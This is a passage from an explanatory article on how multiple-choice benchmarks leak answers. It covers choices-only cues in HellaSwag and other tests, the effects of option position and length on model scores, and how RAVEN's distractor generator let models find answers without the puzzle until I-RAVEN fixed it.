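
BERT, a stronger language model that appeared soon afterwards, could use clues that the filter had missed. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) report in *HellaSwag* that BERT scored 86.7% on SWAG after training. When they trained and tested it on the endings alone, it still scored 74.8%. With the words of each ending also in random order, it scored 60.4%, against 25% for guessing. Because BERT scored well above chance without the original word order, much of the giveaway must have been in the choice of words.

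Zellers and colleagues then ran the filter with BERT as the classifier. On endings from SWAG's old generator, BERT's accuracy never fell below about 75%, because the generator could not produce enough endings that passed for human-written. On the endings GPT wrote for video captions, BERT's accuracy fell below 30%. The researchers therefore used GPT to write HellaSwag's wrong endings and BERT to filter them.

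The filter worked less well on longer endings. For the WikiHow items, it brought BERT's accuracy down to about 40% with two-sentence endings and 50% with three-sentence endings. A longer text gives the model writing it more chances to make a noticeable mistake. The designers settled on two sentences as a compromise, since people found those items easy and BERT still did poorly on them.

The filter kept BERT from detecting the difference between correct and wrong endings but did not remove it, as T5-Large and Qwen3-4B later learned to pick most of HellaSwag's correct endings without the context.

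Mistakes in grammar and spelling are among the clues such models can use. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Flash check all 10,042 items in HellaSwag's public validation set, and compared a sample of its judgements with those of two sets of human annotators. Gemini found such mistakes in the correct ending of 24.1% of items and in at least one distractor of 68.6%.

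Part of the gap between those figures arises because each item has three distractors, and so three chances of a mistake. If mistakes occurred independently, a rate of 32% per distractor would produce the 68.6%. The rate would be higher if mistakes tended to cluster in the same items. Poor grammar is therefore a cue, though possibly a modest one.

Implausible wording in the distractors may be the stronger cue. Gemini judged that 85.1% of items had distractors with utterly implausible wording. Llama 3.2 1B, given the context, scored 64% on those items and 62% overall, which implies a score of only about 50% on the rest.

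Medical tests can have the same weakness. MedHallu pairs the conclusion of a published study with a false one written by a language model. Using only their six features, Namjoo and colleagues ranked a random pair of true and false answers correctly 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Word count alone gave 71%, so the two kinds of answer differ in more than length.

Adding machine-written distractors to an existing test, as MMLU-Pro did, carries the same risk. The correct answer is never among the additions, so anything that marks an option as machine-written also marks it as wrong. If six such distractors were added to a four-option test, a test-taker who recognised them all and guessed among the original four options would have an expected chance-corrected score of 0.17.

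Chandak and colleagues found a high options-only score on YourBench's imitation of MMLU, which suggests that wording can give the answer away even when one model writes all the options. The model still has to do two different things, because the right option must state something its source document supports and the wrong ones must be made up.

Balepur and colleagues advise test designers to produce correct and incorrect options by the same method. One way is to take the distractors from text that people wrote for other purposes. *PerCoR* (2025), a Persian sentence-completion test, uses real continuations of other passages as its distractors. *PerCoR* also applies the method to HellaSwag to create a harder version. People scored 83% on this version, compared with 90% on the original, but these scores alone don't show how hard it would be for a model to tell the new endings apart without the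 context.

### Judging one option at a time

Balepur and colleagues (2024) tried to find out how much of a model's choices-only score comes from single options and how much from comparing them. They showed the model each of an item's four options separately, without the question, and asked whether it was true or false. A model tested this way can use patterns in individual answers, such as an association between the word "always" and false answers, but it cannot identify an odd one out.

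Four true-or-false verdicts are not directly comparable with one choice among four, so the researchers converted them into a score for each item:

- If the model called no option true, it got 0.25, the expected score of a random guess.
- If it called some options true but the correct one was not among them, it got 0.
- If the correct option was one of *n* options that it called true, it got 1/*n*.

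For instance, a model that labels both the correct option and one distractor as true gets 0.5, as if it had narrowed the choice to those two and guessed.

Under this rule, a model with no information averages 0.25, the same as chance on an ordinary four-option item, however readily it says "true". If it calls *n* options true at random, the correct one is among them with probability *n*/4, and the model then earns 1/*n*, so its expected score is *n*/4 × 1/*n* = 1/4.

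Without the question, LLaMA-2 70B, Mixtral and Phi-2 scored lower on ARC and MMLU when they judged the options one at a time than when they saw all four together. The researchers left out a fourth model, Falcon, because it could barely judge single options as true or false. They concluded that expectations about single options do not fully explain the scores from the options alone, and that the models probably also reason about the options as a group.

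The results on HellaSwag were mixed. LLaMA-2 again did better when given all four endings than when given one at a time. It even did better with four endings and no context than with single endings and the context, so for this model the other endings were more informative than the context. Mixtral and Phi-2 did better on single endings than on the full list. The researchers suggest that these two models relied mainly on cues within each ending and may have had difficulty with the length of the full list.

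The lower scores on ARC and MMLU are weaker evidence for group reasoning than they seem, because a true-or-false verdict leaves out how likely the model considers each option. Suppose a model gives four options a 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% chance of being correct. Judging them one at a time, it may call all four false and receive 0.25. Asked to choose one, it would pick the first and, if its estimates were accurate, be right 40% of the time. Its score would rise without it using any information about how the options relate to one another.

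One of the study's checks suggests that such details matter. The main experiments used the models' default settings, which can make replies somewhat random. When Balepur and colleagues made LLaMA-2 always give its most probable reply, its single-option score rose on all three datasets, but it still did not account for the whole choices-only score.

Ranking the options by a numerical score avoids the loss. Chizhov and colleagues did this on HellaSwag by calculating the average probability a model gave the words of each ending and counting the most probable ending as its choice. Without the context, eight models with one to two billion parameters scored between 32% and 52%, and two with 32 billion, Qwen 2.5 and OLMo 2, scored 62% and 65%. Some of this success comes from length, since the method favours longer endings and the distractors are often shorter. None of it can come from spotting that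 one ending is the odd one out or paraphrases another, because the model processed each ending separately.

The researchers also showed the two larger models all four endings at once, again without the context, and asked for the number of the best one. Qwen's score rose to 70%, while OLMo's fell to 50%. Besides letting the models compare the endings, this method required them to follow an instruction and reply in the right format. For OLMo, any benefit from comparing the endings was too small to offset these added demands.

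## How do the position and length of the options affect the score?

Moving the correct option from A to D, or adding ten words to it, can change a model's score even though the question still requires the same knowledge. Position can affect the score for two reasons. The test may have an uneven answer key, which puts the correct option at some positions more often than at others. The model may also have selection bias, a tendency to choose certain positions or letters regardless of what they contain.

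### When an uneven key matters

Suppose a model ignores what the options say. It picks position *i* with probability pᵢ, and the correct option is there with probability kᵢ. With *n* positions, the model's accuracy is:

p₁k₁ + p₂k₂ + … + pₙkₙ

If the correct answers are spread evenly across the *n* positions, every k equals 1/*n*, so the sum is (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)/*n*. The model's probabilities add up to 1, so this equals 1/*n*. On a balanced four-option test, a model that always answers A scores 25%, the same as one that guesses evenly.

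Now take a key that puts the correct option first on 10% of items, second on 20%, third on 50% and fourth on 20%:

| What the model does | Calculation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the third option | 1 × 0.5 | 50% |
| Always picks the first option | 1 × 0.1 | 10% |
| Picks all four equally often | 0.25 × (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.2) | 25% |
| Picks them 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time | 0.04 + 0.06 + 0.10 + 0.02 | 22% |

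A model that guesses each position equally often still gets 25%. In any test with *n* options per question, the accuracy of a model that ignores the content differs from 1/*n* by the sum of (pᵢ − 1/*n*)(kᵢ − 1/*n*) over all positions. This sum is zero if either the model's choices or the key is spread evenly across positions, so the score changes only when both are uneven, and it can fall as well as rise.

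Both faults were present when Llama 3.1 8B took Ovcharov's filtered Ukrainian exam. The model answered A almost every time, and its score was close to what its letter preferences alone would produce. This implies that A was correct on roughly 29% of those items. This mild imbalance was enough to lift the model's score above 25%.

Selection bias can also hide clues to the correct answer in the options. A model that almost always answers A can make little use of clues in their wording, so a near-chance score without the questions is weak evidence that the options contain none.

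### What shuffling removes

Shuffling the options at random gives every position the same chance of holding the correct one, but a small test will still be slightly uneven. With 100 four-option items, the number of correct answers at A has a standard deviation of about 4, so a count of 30 instead of the expected 25 would not be surprising. A tester can balance the positions exactly by asking each item four times, each time moving every option along one place and the last option to the front.

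Neither method removes cues in the wording. Shuffling breaks the link between position and correctness, but each option keeps its text. In the creosote bush item, the correct option would be just as long and as cautiously worded at A as it was at C.

A balanced key also leaves individual answers unstable, because the 1/*n* result is an average over positions. Suppose a model knows the answers to half the items on a four-option test and picks A on the rest. With a balanced key it scores 62.5%, which is the half it knows plus a quarter of the other half. It would score 100% if every correct option were at A, and 50% if every correct option were at B. Whether it gets the mark on an item it doesn't know depends entirely on the order of the options.

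### How much the order matters

*Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2023) was an early study of this effect. GPT-4 scored 57% on abstract algebra questions from MMLU with the options in their usual order. Using the correct answers to choose new orders, the researchers could lower the score to 27% or raise it to 80%. On a logic test where GPT-4 scored 92.3%, its lowest and highest scores were still 13 points apart. For InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, they were about 74 points apart on the same test.

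Nobody would hit either of these extremes by choosing an order without looking at the answers. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka conjectured that the effect occurs when the model is unsure which of its top two or three choices is right, and the positions of those choices then determine which one it picks.

A model that often answers A might be favoring the letter itself or the first position in the list. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* that the letter matters more. Across 20 models and three benchmarks, they found that models gave certain letters extra probability whatever the options contained. Position had a less regular effect, which varied with the model and the task.

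PriDe corrects for a model's preference for certain option letters. It estimates these preferences by reordering the options of a few items, then divides the model's letter probabilities on the remaining items by those estimates. It doesn't need to know which answers are correct.

Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, show why such a correction can make a model look less biased without making its answers more stable. They tested 41 versions of openly available models on 12 benchmarks, rotating the options of each item through every position. They say that an item "flips" if the model chooses different content in different rotations. If an item doesn't flip, the model's choice lands once on each letter as the options rotate, so it cannot make the letter totals uneven. Only the flipping items can. The researchers prove that:

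unevenness of all answers = share of items that flip × unevenness of the answers on those items

Unevenness here means the standard deviation of the letters' shares of the answers. The invented model above flips on half the items and always picks A on them. On those items the shares are 100%, 0%, 0% and 0%, with a standard deviation of 0.433. Across the whole test, A gets 62.5% of the answers and each other letter gets 12.5%, so the standard deviation is 0.217, half as much. A model that flipped on every item but favoured A half as strongly would have the same overall figure, although none of its answers would be stable.

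The flip rate fell as accuracy rose, with a rank correlation of −0.95. Within a benchmark, items were more likely to flip when the model gave its two leading options similar probabilities. This fits the 2023 conjecture about uncertainty, though Ok and colleagues note that their data don't establish the cause.

They compared PriDe with another remedy, which asks each question with the options in one order and again in reverse, multiplies the two probabilities for each option, and picks the largest product. These are their results on benchmarks with at least three options:

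| Remedy | Accuracy gap between the best and worst positions for the correct option (points) | Pairs of models whose ranking depends on the order | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in items always given the same wrong answer (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 | 15.4% | – | – |
| PriDe | 9.6 | 15.4% | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Both orders | 8.2 | 10.6% | +2.8 | +6.2 |
| PriDe, then both orders | 5.3 | 10.6% | +2.9 | +6.6 |

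PriDe narrowed the accuracy gap almost as much as asking each question in both orders, but it hardly changed how many items flipped and did not make the model rankings more stable. Asking in both orders removed about a third of the flips, but many of the newly stable answers were wrong, so a tester who looked only at consistency would overrate the improvement.

With four options, reversing the order swaps A with D and B with C. This cancels out a steady preference for earlier letters, but not a preference for A and D over B and C, because in that case each option moves between two equally preferred letters.

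Guda, Francis and colleagues (2025) go further in *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs*, taking a majority vote over the model's answers to many orders of the options. Four options have 24 possible orders and ten have more than 3.6 million, so the amount of computation soon becomes a problem. Their method reduces it by storing the model's work on the question and reusing it for each order.

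### Newer models

Larger models and models that reason before answering are usually less sensitive to position. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) moved the correct option of every MMLU item to A, then to B, C and D. The table shows the gap in accuracy between the best and worst positions, in percentage points. None of these models used its extended "thinking" mode.

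| Model | Immediate answer | Immediate answer, five examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Step-by-step reasoning, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

Reasoning helped most of the models, but GPT-5.2's gap was largest when it had both worked examples and an instruction to reason. The gap also varied with language. When Li and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning on a translated MMLU, GPT-5.2's gap was 20.8 points in Chinese, and Qwen3-32B's was 29.5 in Arabic. DeepSeek-V4's gap stayed below 4 points in all five languages tested.

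The researchers conclude that models with extended thinking are nearly immune to position bias. The evidence from multiple-choice tests comes from two DeepSeek models, one of which had little bias to begin with. The conclusion may well hold for other reasoning models, but GPT-5.2's results suggest checking each one in the language and format of the test.

The 56.9-point gap for Qwen3-1.7B appeared when the prompt included five solved examples. Without them, the gap was 15.3 points. Solved examples show a model what kind of reply to give, but also which positions held the correct answers.

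### Questions made of random words

Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, built NonsenseQA, a test on which no knowledge could help. Each of the 1,000 questions consists of 5 to 20 random words and has four options of one to six random words each. The researchers marked one option as correct at random.

The researchers gave 13 open models five solved nonsense items and then a sixth to answer. In most runs, they moved the correct option to the same position in all six. If that position was C, a model could always be right by repeating the answer from the examples, even if it had no preference for C of its own. The examples let the model shift its choices (the p's in the formula) to match the key (the k's).

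With the usual lettered options, average accuracy ranged from 40% for Ministral 3 to 95% for GPT-OSS-20B. GPT-OSS's reasoning explicitly mentioned the earlier answers. Qwen3-8B's reasoning didn't, but the model still averaged 67%.

Nowak and colleagues then replaced the letter in front of every option with a dash and asked the model to write out its chosen option in full. A small separate program compared the meaning of the reply with that of each option and selected the closest match. Together, the two changes brought the averages down to between 27% and 54%. When the researchers tried each change alone, full-text answers reduced the bias more than dashes did, so the letters themselves were only part of the problem.

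The exact figures for NonsenseQA are uncertain. When the correct options stayed at their random positions, every model should have scored about 25%. According to the paper's discussion, they did, but its detailed results list scores between 34% and 99% for the same condition with lettered options. No model could predict a random key that well, and the averages above appear to include that run. The broad result is still plausible, because a model can easily copy an answer that is the same in all five examples.

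On five real benchmarks, the new method cut the variance in accuracy between different orders of the options to about a third of its former level, on average. Variance is in squared units, so the typical spread in percentage points fell by just over 40%. The benefit varied widely by benchmark. Variance fell to 11% of its former level on CommonsenseQA, a five-option test of everyday knowledge, but only to 99% on MMLU-Pro.

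The researchers acknowledge that the method does not remove position bias, because an option marked with a dash is still first or last in the list. On MMLU-Pro, with lettered options, Phi-4 scored 58.5% in the original order but averaged 43.2% over all the orders tested.

The change can also lower scores. GPT-OSS-20B's average on CommonsenseQA fell from 82.7% to 72.3%. But in the benchmark's original order, it fell only from 74.3% to 72.2%, which suggests that much of the lost accuracy had come from copying the examples' answer position.

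### Length as a cue

The formula for position also works for length. If we number an item's options from longest to shortest instead of from first to last, k₁ is the probability that the longest option is correct. Shuffling the options cannot even out the probabilities across lengths, because it doesn't change which option is longest.

Writers' habit of qualifying the correct option raises k₁, which was 34.6% on the Spanish health examinations.

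A model's preference for longer options affects its score only if length and correctness are related, just as a preference for a letter matters only if the correct answers are unevenly spread across the letters. *Large Language Models Badly Generalize across Option Length* (2025) describes a simple way to test for a length preference. For a question about the capital of France, the tester replaces "Paris" with "Paris, a city renowned for its art, fashion, and cuisine", or lengthens a wrong option, such as "Berlin", in the same way. The extra words must not help answer the question, so any consistent change in accuracy should come from the length.

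Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas (2026), in *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, did something similar with models that can process images. The models saw a photograph and chose among four descriptions, which GPT-4o had rewritten in longer and shorter versions. These are the accuracies on photographs of birds when the descriptions didn't name the species:

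| Model | All options long | All options short | Only the correct option short | Only the correct option long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.2% | 62.8% | 45.2% | 92.8% |
| o4-mini | 71.7% | 66.0% | 44.3% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.3% | 54.5% | 54.5% | 80.0% |

The fairest comparisons keep the correct option the same length and change only the distractors. When all four options were short, lengthening the distractors lowered GPT-4o's score by 17.6 points. When all four were long, shortening the distractors raised it by 21.6 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score didn't fall in the first comparison and rose by 14.7 points in the second. On photographs of dogs, however, longer distractors lowered its accuracy from 69.2% to 57.5%.

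A longer description also includes more detail, but detail should make a false description easier to reject, because more of it can conflict with the photograph. Accuracy fell anyway, so a preference for length is the more likely explanation. However, GPT-4o may have written better distractors when it had more words to use.

When the options named the species, GPT-4o scored 80.3% if only the correct option was short and 95.8% if only the correct option was long. This 15.5-point gap is about a third of the gap without names. Atabuzzaman and colleagues also found that blurring the photographs strengthened the preference for longer options. Both results suggest that models rely more on length when they have less other information, and a model that doesn't see the question has even less.

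### When the scoring method favours a length

Length can affect the score even when the model isn't asked to choose among the options. In such tests, the tester computes the model's probability for each option separately, as the original TruthfulQA program did, and counts the most probable one as the model's answer.

The probability of a whole option is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Testers usually add the logarithms of those probabilities instead, which gives the same ranking. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so every extra token lowers the total or leaves it unchanged. Here are two invented options:

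| Option | Tokens | Log-probability per token | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 5 | −1.0 | −5.0 | −1.0 |
| Long | 12 | −0.6 | −7.2 | −0.6 |

The short option is about nine times as probable as the long one, so it scores higher when the log-probabilities of each option's tokens are summed. When they are averaged instead, the long option scores higher because each of its tokens is easier to predict.

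The sum measures how likely the model is to produce exactly those words, not how likely the option is to be correct. There are many ways to phrase a long answer, and each phrasing gets only a share of the probability, even if the model is sure of the content. Dividing by the number of tokens, a form of length normalisation, removes the automatic penalty on long options but can favour them instead. Suppose the writer pads the short option with six highly predictable tokens, each with a log-probability of −0.1. Its sum drops to −5.6, but its average over 11 tokens rises to about −0.51, and it now beats the long option on both measures even though the padding adds no new content.

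A third rule is directly relevant to tests that models can answer without the question. Borchmann (2024) notes in *In Case You Missed It* that some testers divide an option's probability given the question by its probability after only the word "Answer:". This reduces the credit an option gets for being likely even without the question, perhaps because it is short or uses common words.

According to Borchmann, the choice among such rules is partly arbitrary and can change how models rank. Showing the model all the options and scoring only the letter avoids this choice, because each answer is then likely to be a single token. This switch raised Llama 3.1 70B's score on the harder part of ARC from 64% to 93%. Length probably doesn't explain most of that gain, because Borchmann estimates that 31% of those questions are hard to answer without comparing the options. For example, one question asks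 which item has the greatest mass, and "puppy" is correct if the alternatives are a chicken and a lizard, but not if one of them is a horse.

However, scoring by letter reintroduces selection bias and lets the model compare the options for giveaways, such as an odd one out. Borchmann acknowledges order effects and easier pattern-spotting as possible drawbacks but still recommends showing all the options for most multiple-choice tests.

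## How could RAVEN puzzles be solved without seeing the puzzle?

A model that saw only the candidate answers to RAVEN's puzzles picked the right one 94.2% of the time, when random guessing would score 12.5%. The puzzles are pictures without words, drawn by a computer program, so the model could not have relied on cautious or detailed wording, or on the habits of a human writer. It succeeded because the program's method of making distractors left the right answer resembling the other candidates more closely than any distractor did.

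### What a puzzle contains

RAVEN imitates Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test that the psychologist John Raven developed in the 1930s. Each item shows a pattern with one piece missing, and the test-taker chooses the piece that completes it. As Yang and Kunda explain in *Computational Models of Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices* (2023), people's scores correlate strongly with their scores on other intelligence tests, which made the format attractive to AI researchers too.

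The standard version of Raven's test has 60 items, far too few to train a neural network. RAVEN, which Chi Zhang and colleagues released in 2019, has 70,000. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of pictures with the bottom-right one missing. The solver sees the other eight pictures and chooses the missing one from eight candidates.

Rules determine how the pictures change along each row. They apply to the type of shape, its size, its shade of grey, and either the number of shapes or their positions. *Deep Learning Methods for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (Małkiński and Mańdziuk, 2022) gives an example with three rules. Every row contains the same three shapes, the shapes within a row are all the same size, and the shade value in the third picture is the sum of the values in the first two. A solver can work out such rules from the two complete rows and apply them to the third. The angle of the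 shapes follows no rule and is only a distraction.

The puzzles come in seven layouts. Three have a single group of shapes, which follows four rules. The other four have two groups, such as one on the left and one on the right, and each group follows four rules of its own. That makes 44 rules across the seven layouts, or an average of about 6.3 per puzzle.

### One change per distractor

Yang and Kunda read the source code of the program that generates RAVEN puzzles to see how it makes distractors. For each of the seven, it copies the correct answer and changes one attribute, making a different change each time.

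This method works well when solvers start from the puzzle, because each distractor breaks only one rule and they can't reject it without finding that rule. A solver who misses the colour rule, for instance, cannot choose between the correct answer and the distractors that differ from it in colour.

A solver who starts from the candidates can exploit the same design. In the invented set below, two distractors change the shape, two the size and three the colour. The last column shows how many attributes differ between each candidate and the other seven, summed over the seven comparisons.

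| Candidate | Shape | Size | Colour | Total differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | square | large | white | 11 |
| 2 | circle | large | black | 12 |
| 3 | square | small | black | 12 |
| 4 | square | large | light grey | 11 |
| 5 | square | large | black | 7 |
| 6 | triangle | large | black | 12 |
| 7 | square | medium | black | 12 |
| 8 | square | large | dark grey | 11 |

Six candidates are square, six are large and five are black. Without seeing the puzzle or knowing its rules, a model can find the correct answer, candidate 5, by combining the most common value of each attribute to get a large black square.

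Counting differences gives the same result. The correct answer differs from each of the seven distractors in one attribute, so its total is 7. The circle differs from the correct answer in one attribute and from the triangle in one. It differs from each of the other five distractors in two, because they are square and each has a changed size or colour. Its total is 1 + 1 + 10 = 12.

The numbers in the example are not special. Suppose that *m* of the seven distractors change the same attribute. They must all give it different new values, or two candidates would be identical. The correct value then appears 8 − *m* times and each wrong value only once, so the correct value is the commonest unless *m* is 7. A distractor in that group differs from the correct answer in one attribute, from the *m* − 1 others in its group in one, and from the remaining 7 − *m* distractors in two. Its total is:

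1 + (*m* − 1) + 2(7 − *m*) = 14 − *m*

A distractor's total number of attribute differences from the other candidates is higher than the correct answer's total of 7 unless all seven distractors change the same attribute. In that case, every candidate differs from every other in exactly one attribute, so counting differences cannot identify the correct answer.

In RAVEN, the cue comes from the way the program builds the candidate answers, so a system that could read all their attributes perfectly could usually pick the right one without seeing the puzzle. Cues in language tests, such as cautious wording, are usually less reliable.

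The cue is that the correct answer is the option most like the others. The Ohio item about kilograms had a mild version of this cue, but it was stronger in RAVEN because the program made all seven wrong answers in every puzzle by altering the correct one.

An earlier generator by Wang and Su (2015) also made each distractor by changing one attribute of the correct answer, but it had 15 attributes to choose from and changed a different one each time. Such a set is even easier to answer by counting, since each correct value appears on at least seven of the eight candidates. The correct answer's differences from the other candidates still total 7, while every distractor's total 13. Other methods were available by 2010, when software that imitated Raven's original test made some distractors by copying or altering pictures in the grid and others by altering an existing distractor.

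### Models that saw only the candidates

RAVEN provides 42,000 puzzles for training and 14,000 for testing. In 2021, Hu's and Benny's research groups independently reported that models could solve RAVEN puzzles without seeing them. Both groups trained context-blind models, which see only the candidate answers.

Małkiński and Mańdziuk list the results from Hu's group and one from another team. ResNet is a widely used image-recognition network. CoPINet and SCL are networks designed for this kind of puzzle.

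| Model | Accuracy without the puzzle | Chance-corrected score | Accuracy with the puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 71.9% | 0.68 | 53.4% |
| CoPINet | 94.2% | 0.93 | 91.4% |
| SCL | 94.2% | 0.93 | 91.6% |

All three networks did better without the puzzle. The pictures in the grid may have made the pattern among the candidate answers harder for a network to find. But another team's ResNet scored 77.2% with the puzzle, so the gap for ResNet is less impressive than it looks.

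These networks had to learn from examples which features to compare, because they received pictures rather than lists of shapes and sizes and weren't told to count attributes. The majority rule would explain their high scores, though the scores don't prove that they used it. Yang and Kunda likewise attribute the results to the correct answer's position at the centre of the set.

### What the published scores had measured

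In *Learning Perceptual Inference by Contrasting* (2019), Zhang, Jia and colleagues, some of whom had also created RAVEN, reported that CoPINet solved 91.4% of the puzzles, compared with 84.4% for people. They described this as human-level performance and credited much of it to a "contrast module", the part of the network that compares the candidate answers.

The network first represents each candidate, together with the puzzle, as a set of numbers. The module then adds up these sets for all eight candidates and condenses the total into a summary of what they have in common. Finally, it subtracts that summary from each candidate's numbers, leaving what is distinctive about that candidate.

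In a simplified version of the network, removing this module lowered accuracy on RAVEN from 86.2% to 20.8%. Zhang and colleagues concluded that contrasting was arguably crucial to reasoning in machines, as in people. The later context-blind results suggest that the module may instead have helped the network find the centre of the set of candidates. A summary of what the candidates have in common is very close to a list of their most common attributes, so a candidate with little left after the subtraction is probably the correct one.

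Other results in the same paper fit this explanation. On the three layouts with four rules, CoPINet averaged 83.8% and people 85.6%. On the four layouts with eight rules, people's average fell slightly, to 84.1%, but CoPINet's rose to 97.2%. Having twice as many rules to discover should not make a puzzle easier, but extra attributes can help a solver that compares candidates. The seven changes may be spread over more attributes, so that a larger majority of candidates share each correct value.

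The comparison isn't entirely fair, since two of the four-rule layouts are grids of several small shapes, which may be harder for a network to make out. But CoPINet also did worse on a single shape in the centre of the picture (95.1%) than on two groups side by side (99.1%), whereas people did better on the single shape (95.5% against 86.4%).

CoPINet also needed far fewer training examples on RAVEN than on PGM, an older collection of similar puzzles. It scored 44.5% after training on 658 RAVEN puzzles, but needed 300,000 PGM puzzles to reach 43.9%. A network might well learn a majority rule quickly, because it stays the same whatever pattern a puzzle follows. Some of the gap may come from other differences between PGM and RAVEN.

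Even with a shortcut available, CoPINet may have used the puzzle's rules for some of its answers when it could see the puzzle. On I-RAVEN, a version of RAVEN with rebuilt answer sets, it scored 46.1%, about half its original score but well above chance, so it had some ability to use the puzzle.

Some published scores are less suspect than others because some models cannot compare the candidates. SCL normally completes the grid with one candidate at a time and scores each completed grid separately, so it cannot count how many candidates are square. The version that scored 94.2% without the puzzle presumably handled the candidates differently. With the puzzle, SCL scored 95.0% on the rebuilt sets, slightly more than on the original ones, as one would expect if it had been using the rules all along.

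If a model sees all the candidates together, we cannot tell from its original score alone whether it used the puzzle or only the options. Małkiński and Mańdziuk call the published RAVEN results inconclusive and potentially misleading, and urge researchers to use the rebuilt sets instead.

### The leak in PGM

Barrett, Hill and colleagues ran a context-blind test on similar puzzles before RAVEN existed. Their 2018 paper, *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks*, introduced PGM (Procedurally Generated Matrices). Like RAVEN puzzles, PGM puzzles have eight visible pictures and eight candidates, but each has one to four rules, which can apply to shapes or to lines drawn behind them. The researchers trained a large ResNet on the candidates alone because they knew that strong models could exploit regularities in multiple-choice answers.

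That network scored 22.4% on PGM, or 0.11 after correction for chance, compared with 0.68 for the context-blind ResNet on RAVEN. The difference is even more striking because PGM has 1.2 million training puzzles, almost 30 times as many as RAVEN. PGM's candidates clearly contain some information about the answer, but this network picked up much less of it than the ResNet did from RAVEN's candidates.

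A ResNet's score may understate the leak in PGM, as it did in RAVEN, where CoPINet, a network designed to compare candidates, scored 22 points higher than ResNet without the puzzle. CoPINet's contrast module also helped on PGM when the network could see the puzzle, but it added only 9 points, compared with 65 on RAVEN.

How much the candidates gave away depended on the rule. These are the context-blind scores on PGM puzzles with a single rule:

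| Rule | Accuracy without the puzzle |
|---|---|
| OR (the third picture combines the contents of the first two) | 30.1% |
| Consistent union (every row uses the same set of three values) | 28.0% |
| XOR (the third picture keeps what appears in only one of the first two) | 20.2% |
| AND (the third picture keeps what the first two share) | 17.2% |
| Progression (a value increases step by step) | 15.7% |

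Barrett and colleagues do not explain the differences. One possibility is that combining two pictures under OR tends to produce a fuller one, so a preference for crowded candidates helps. The same preference would work poorly under AND, which tends to leave less in the picture.

The training method mattered too. When the researchers also trained the context-blind network to predict which kinds of rule the puzzle contained, its accuracy fell to 13.5%, barely above chance. The candidates were the same, so the leak was still there, but anyone who ran only this version would have missed it.

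Barrett and colleagues then tested whether models could handle puzzles unlike those in their training. Their best model, WReN, saw the puzzle and gave each candidate a separate score. The table compares it with the context-blind ResNet:

| Test puzzles | WReN, with the puzzle | ResNet, without the puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Same kinds as in training | 62.6% | 22.4% |
| Sizes or shades between those in training | 64.4% | 18.4% |
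| New combinations of two familiar rules | 41.9% | 15.0% |
| Sizes or shades beyond the range in training | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Rules about the type of line, absent from training | 14.4% | 14.4% |
| Rules about the colour of shapes, absent from training | 12.5% | 12.5% |

The context-blind scores help interpret the others. WReN scored 41.9% on new combinations of rules, far more than the ResNet scored from the candidates alone, so the puzzle probably contributed a great deal to WReN's score. WReN scored 14.4% on unfamiliar rules about lines, which is slightly above chance, but the ResNet did equally well without the puzzle, so that score is no evidence of reasoning.

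The ResNet's scores fell towards chance on unfamiliar puzzles, which suggests that much of what it had learned was specific to the rules and values in its training. By contrast, the majority rule in RAVEN should work equally well on puzzles with new rules, because it depends only on how the program makes distractors. A model that relied on it could appear to generalise without having understood any of the new rules.

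## How did I-RAVEN remove the giveaway?

I-RAVEN, which Hu's group introduced in 2021, has the same kinds of puzzles as RAVEN but generates the wrong answers differently, so the correct answer is no longer at the centre of the set. Given only the answer options, CoPINet scored 94.2% on the old answer sets but only 14.2% on the new ones, where guessing gets 12.5%.

### Doubling the set three times

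The new method uses an attribute bisection tree, which starts from the correct answer and doubles the number of options three times. Suppose the correct answer is a large black square, as in the earlier example:

1. Choose an attribute, such as shape, and a new value for it, such as circle. Copy the square with that change, which gives two options.
2. Choose a second attribute, such as size, and a new value, such as small. Copy both options with that change, which gives four.
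3. Choose a third attribute, such as colour, and a new value, such as white. Copy all four with that change, which gives eight.

| Candidate | Shape | Size | Colour | Total differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | square | large | black | 12 |
| 2 | circle | large | black | 12 |
| 3 | square | small | black | 12 |
| 4 | circle | small | black | 12 |
| 5 | square | large | white | 12 |
| 6 | circle | large | white | 12 |
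| 7 | square | small | white | 12 |
| 8 | circle | small | white | 12 |

Each value appears four times, so no value is the most common. Counting differences doesn't help either, because every candidate differs from three others in one attribute, from three in two attributes and from one in all three, for a total of 3 + 6 + 3 = 12. In the original example, the correct answer's total was 7 and the distractors' totals were 11 or 12.

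A real answer set has the same structure. *I-RAVEN-X* (Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues, 2025) includes an I-RAVEN puzzle in which three numbers describe each picture. The first number is 3, 6 and 4 across the top row, 4, 3 and 6 across the second, and 6 and 4 in the third, so the missing one is 3. The other two numbers stay the same within each row and are 1 and 7 in the last, so the answer is (3, 1, 7). The eight options are all the combinations of 3 or 7 for the first number, 1 or 2 for the second, and 7 or 5 for the third.

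Doubling the number of options three times requires three attributes that can change. If only two could change, adding one new value for each would give only four options. Combining two values of one attribute with four of the other would give eight, and each attribute's values would still be equally common. If only one attribute could change, each of the eight options would need a different value of it, and again no option would stand out.

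### What the candidates might still reveal

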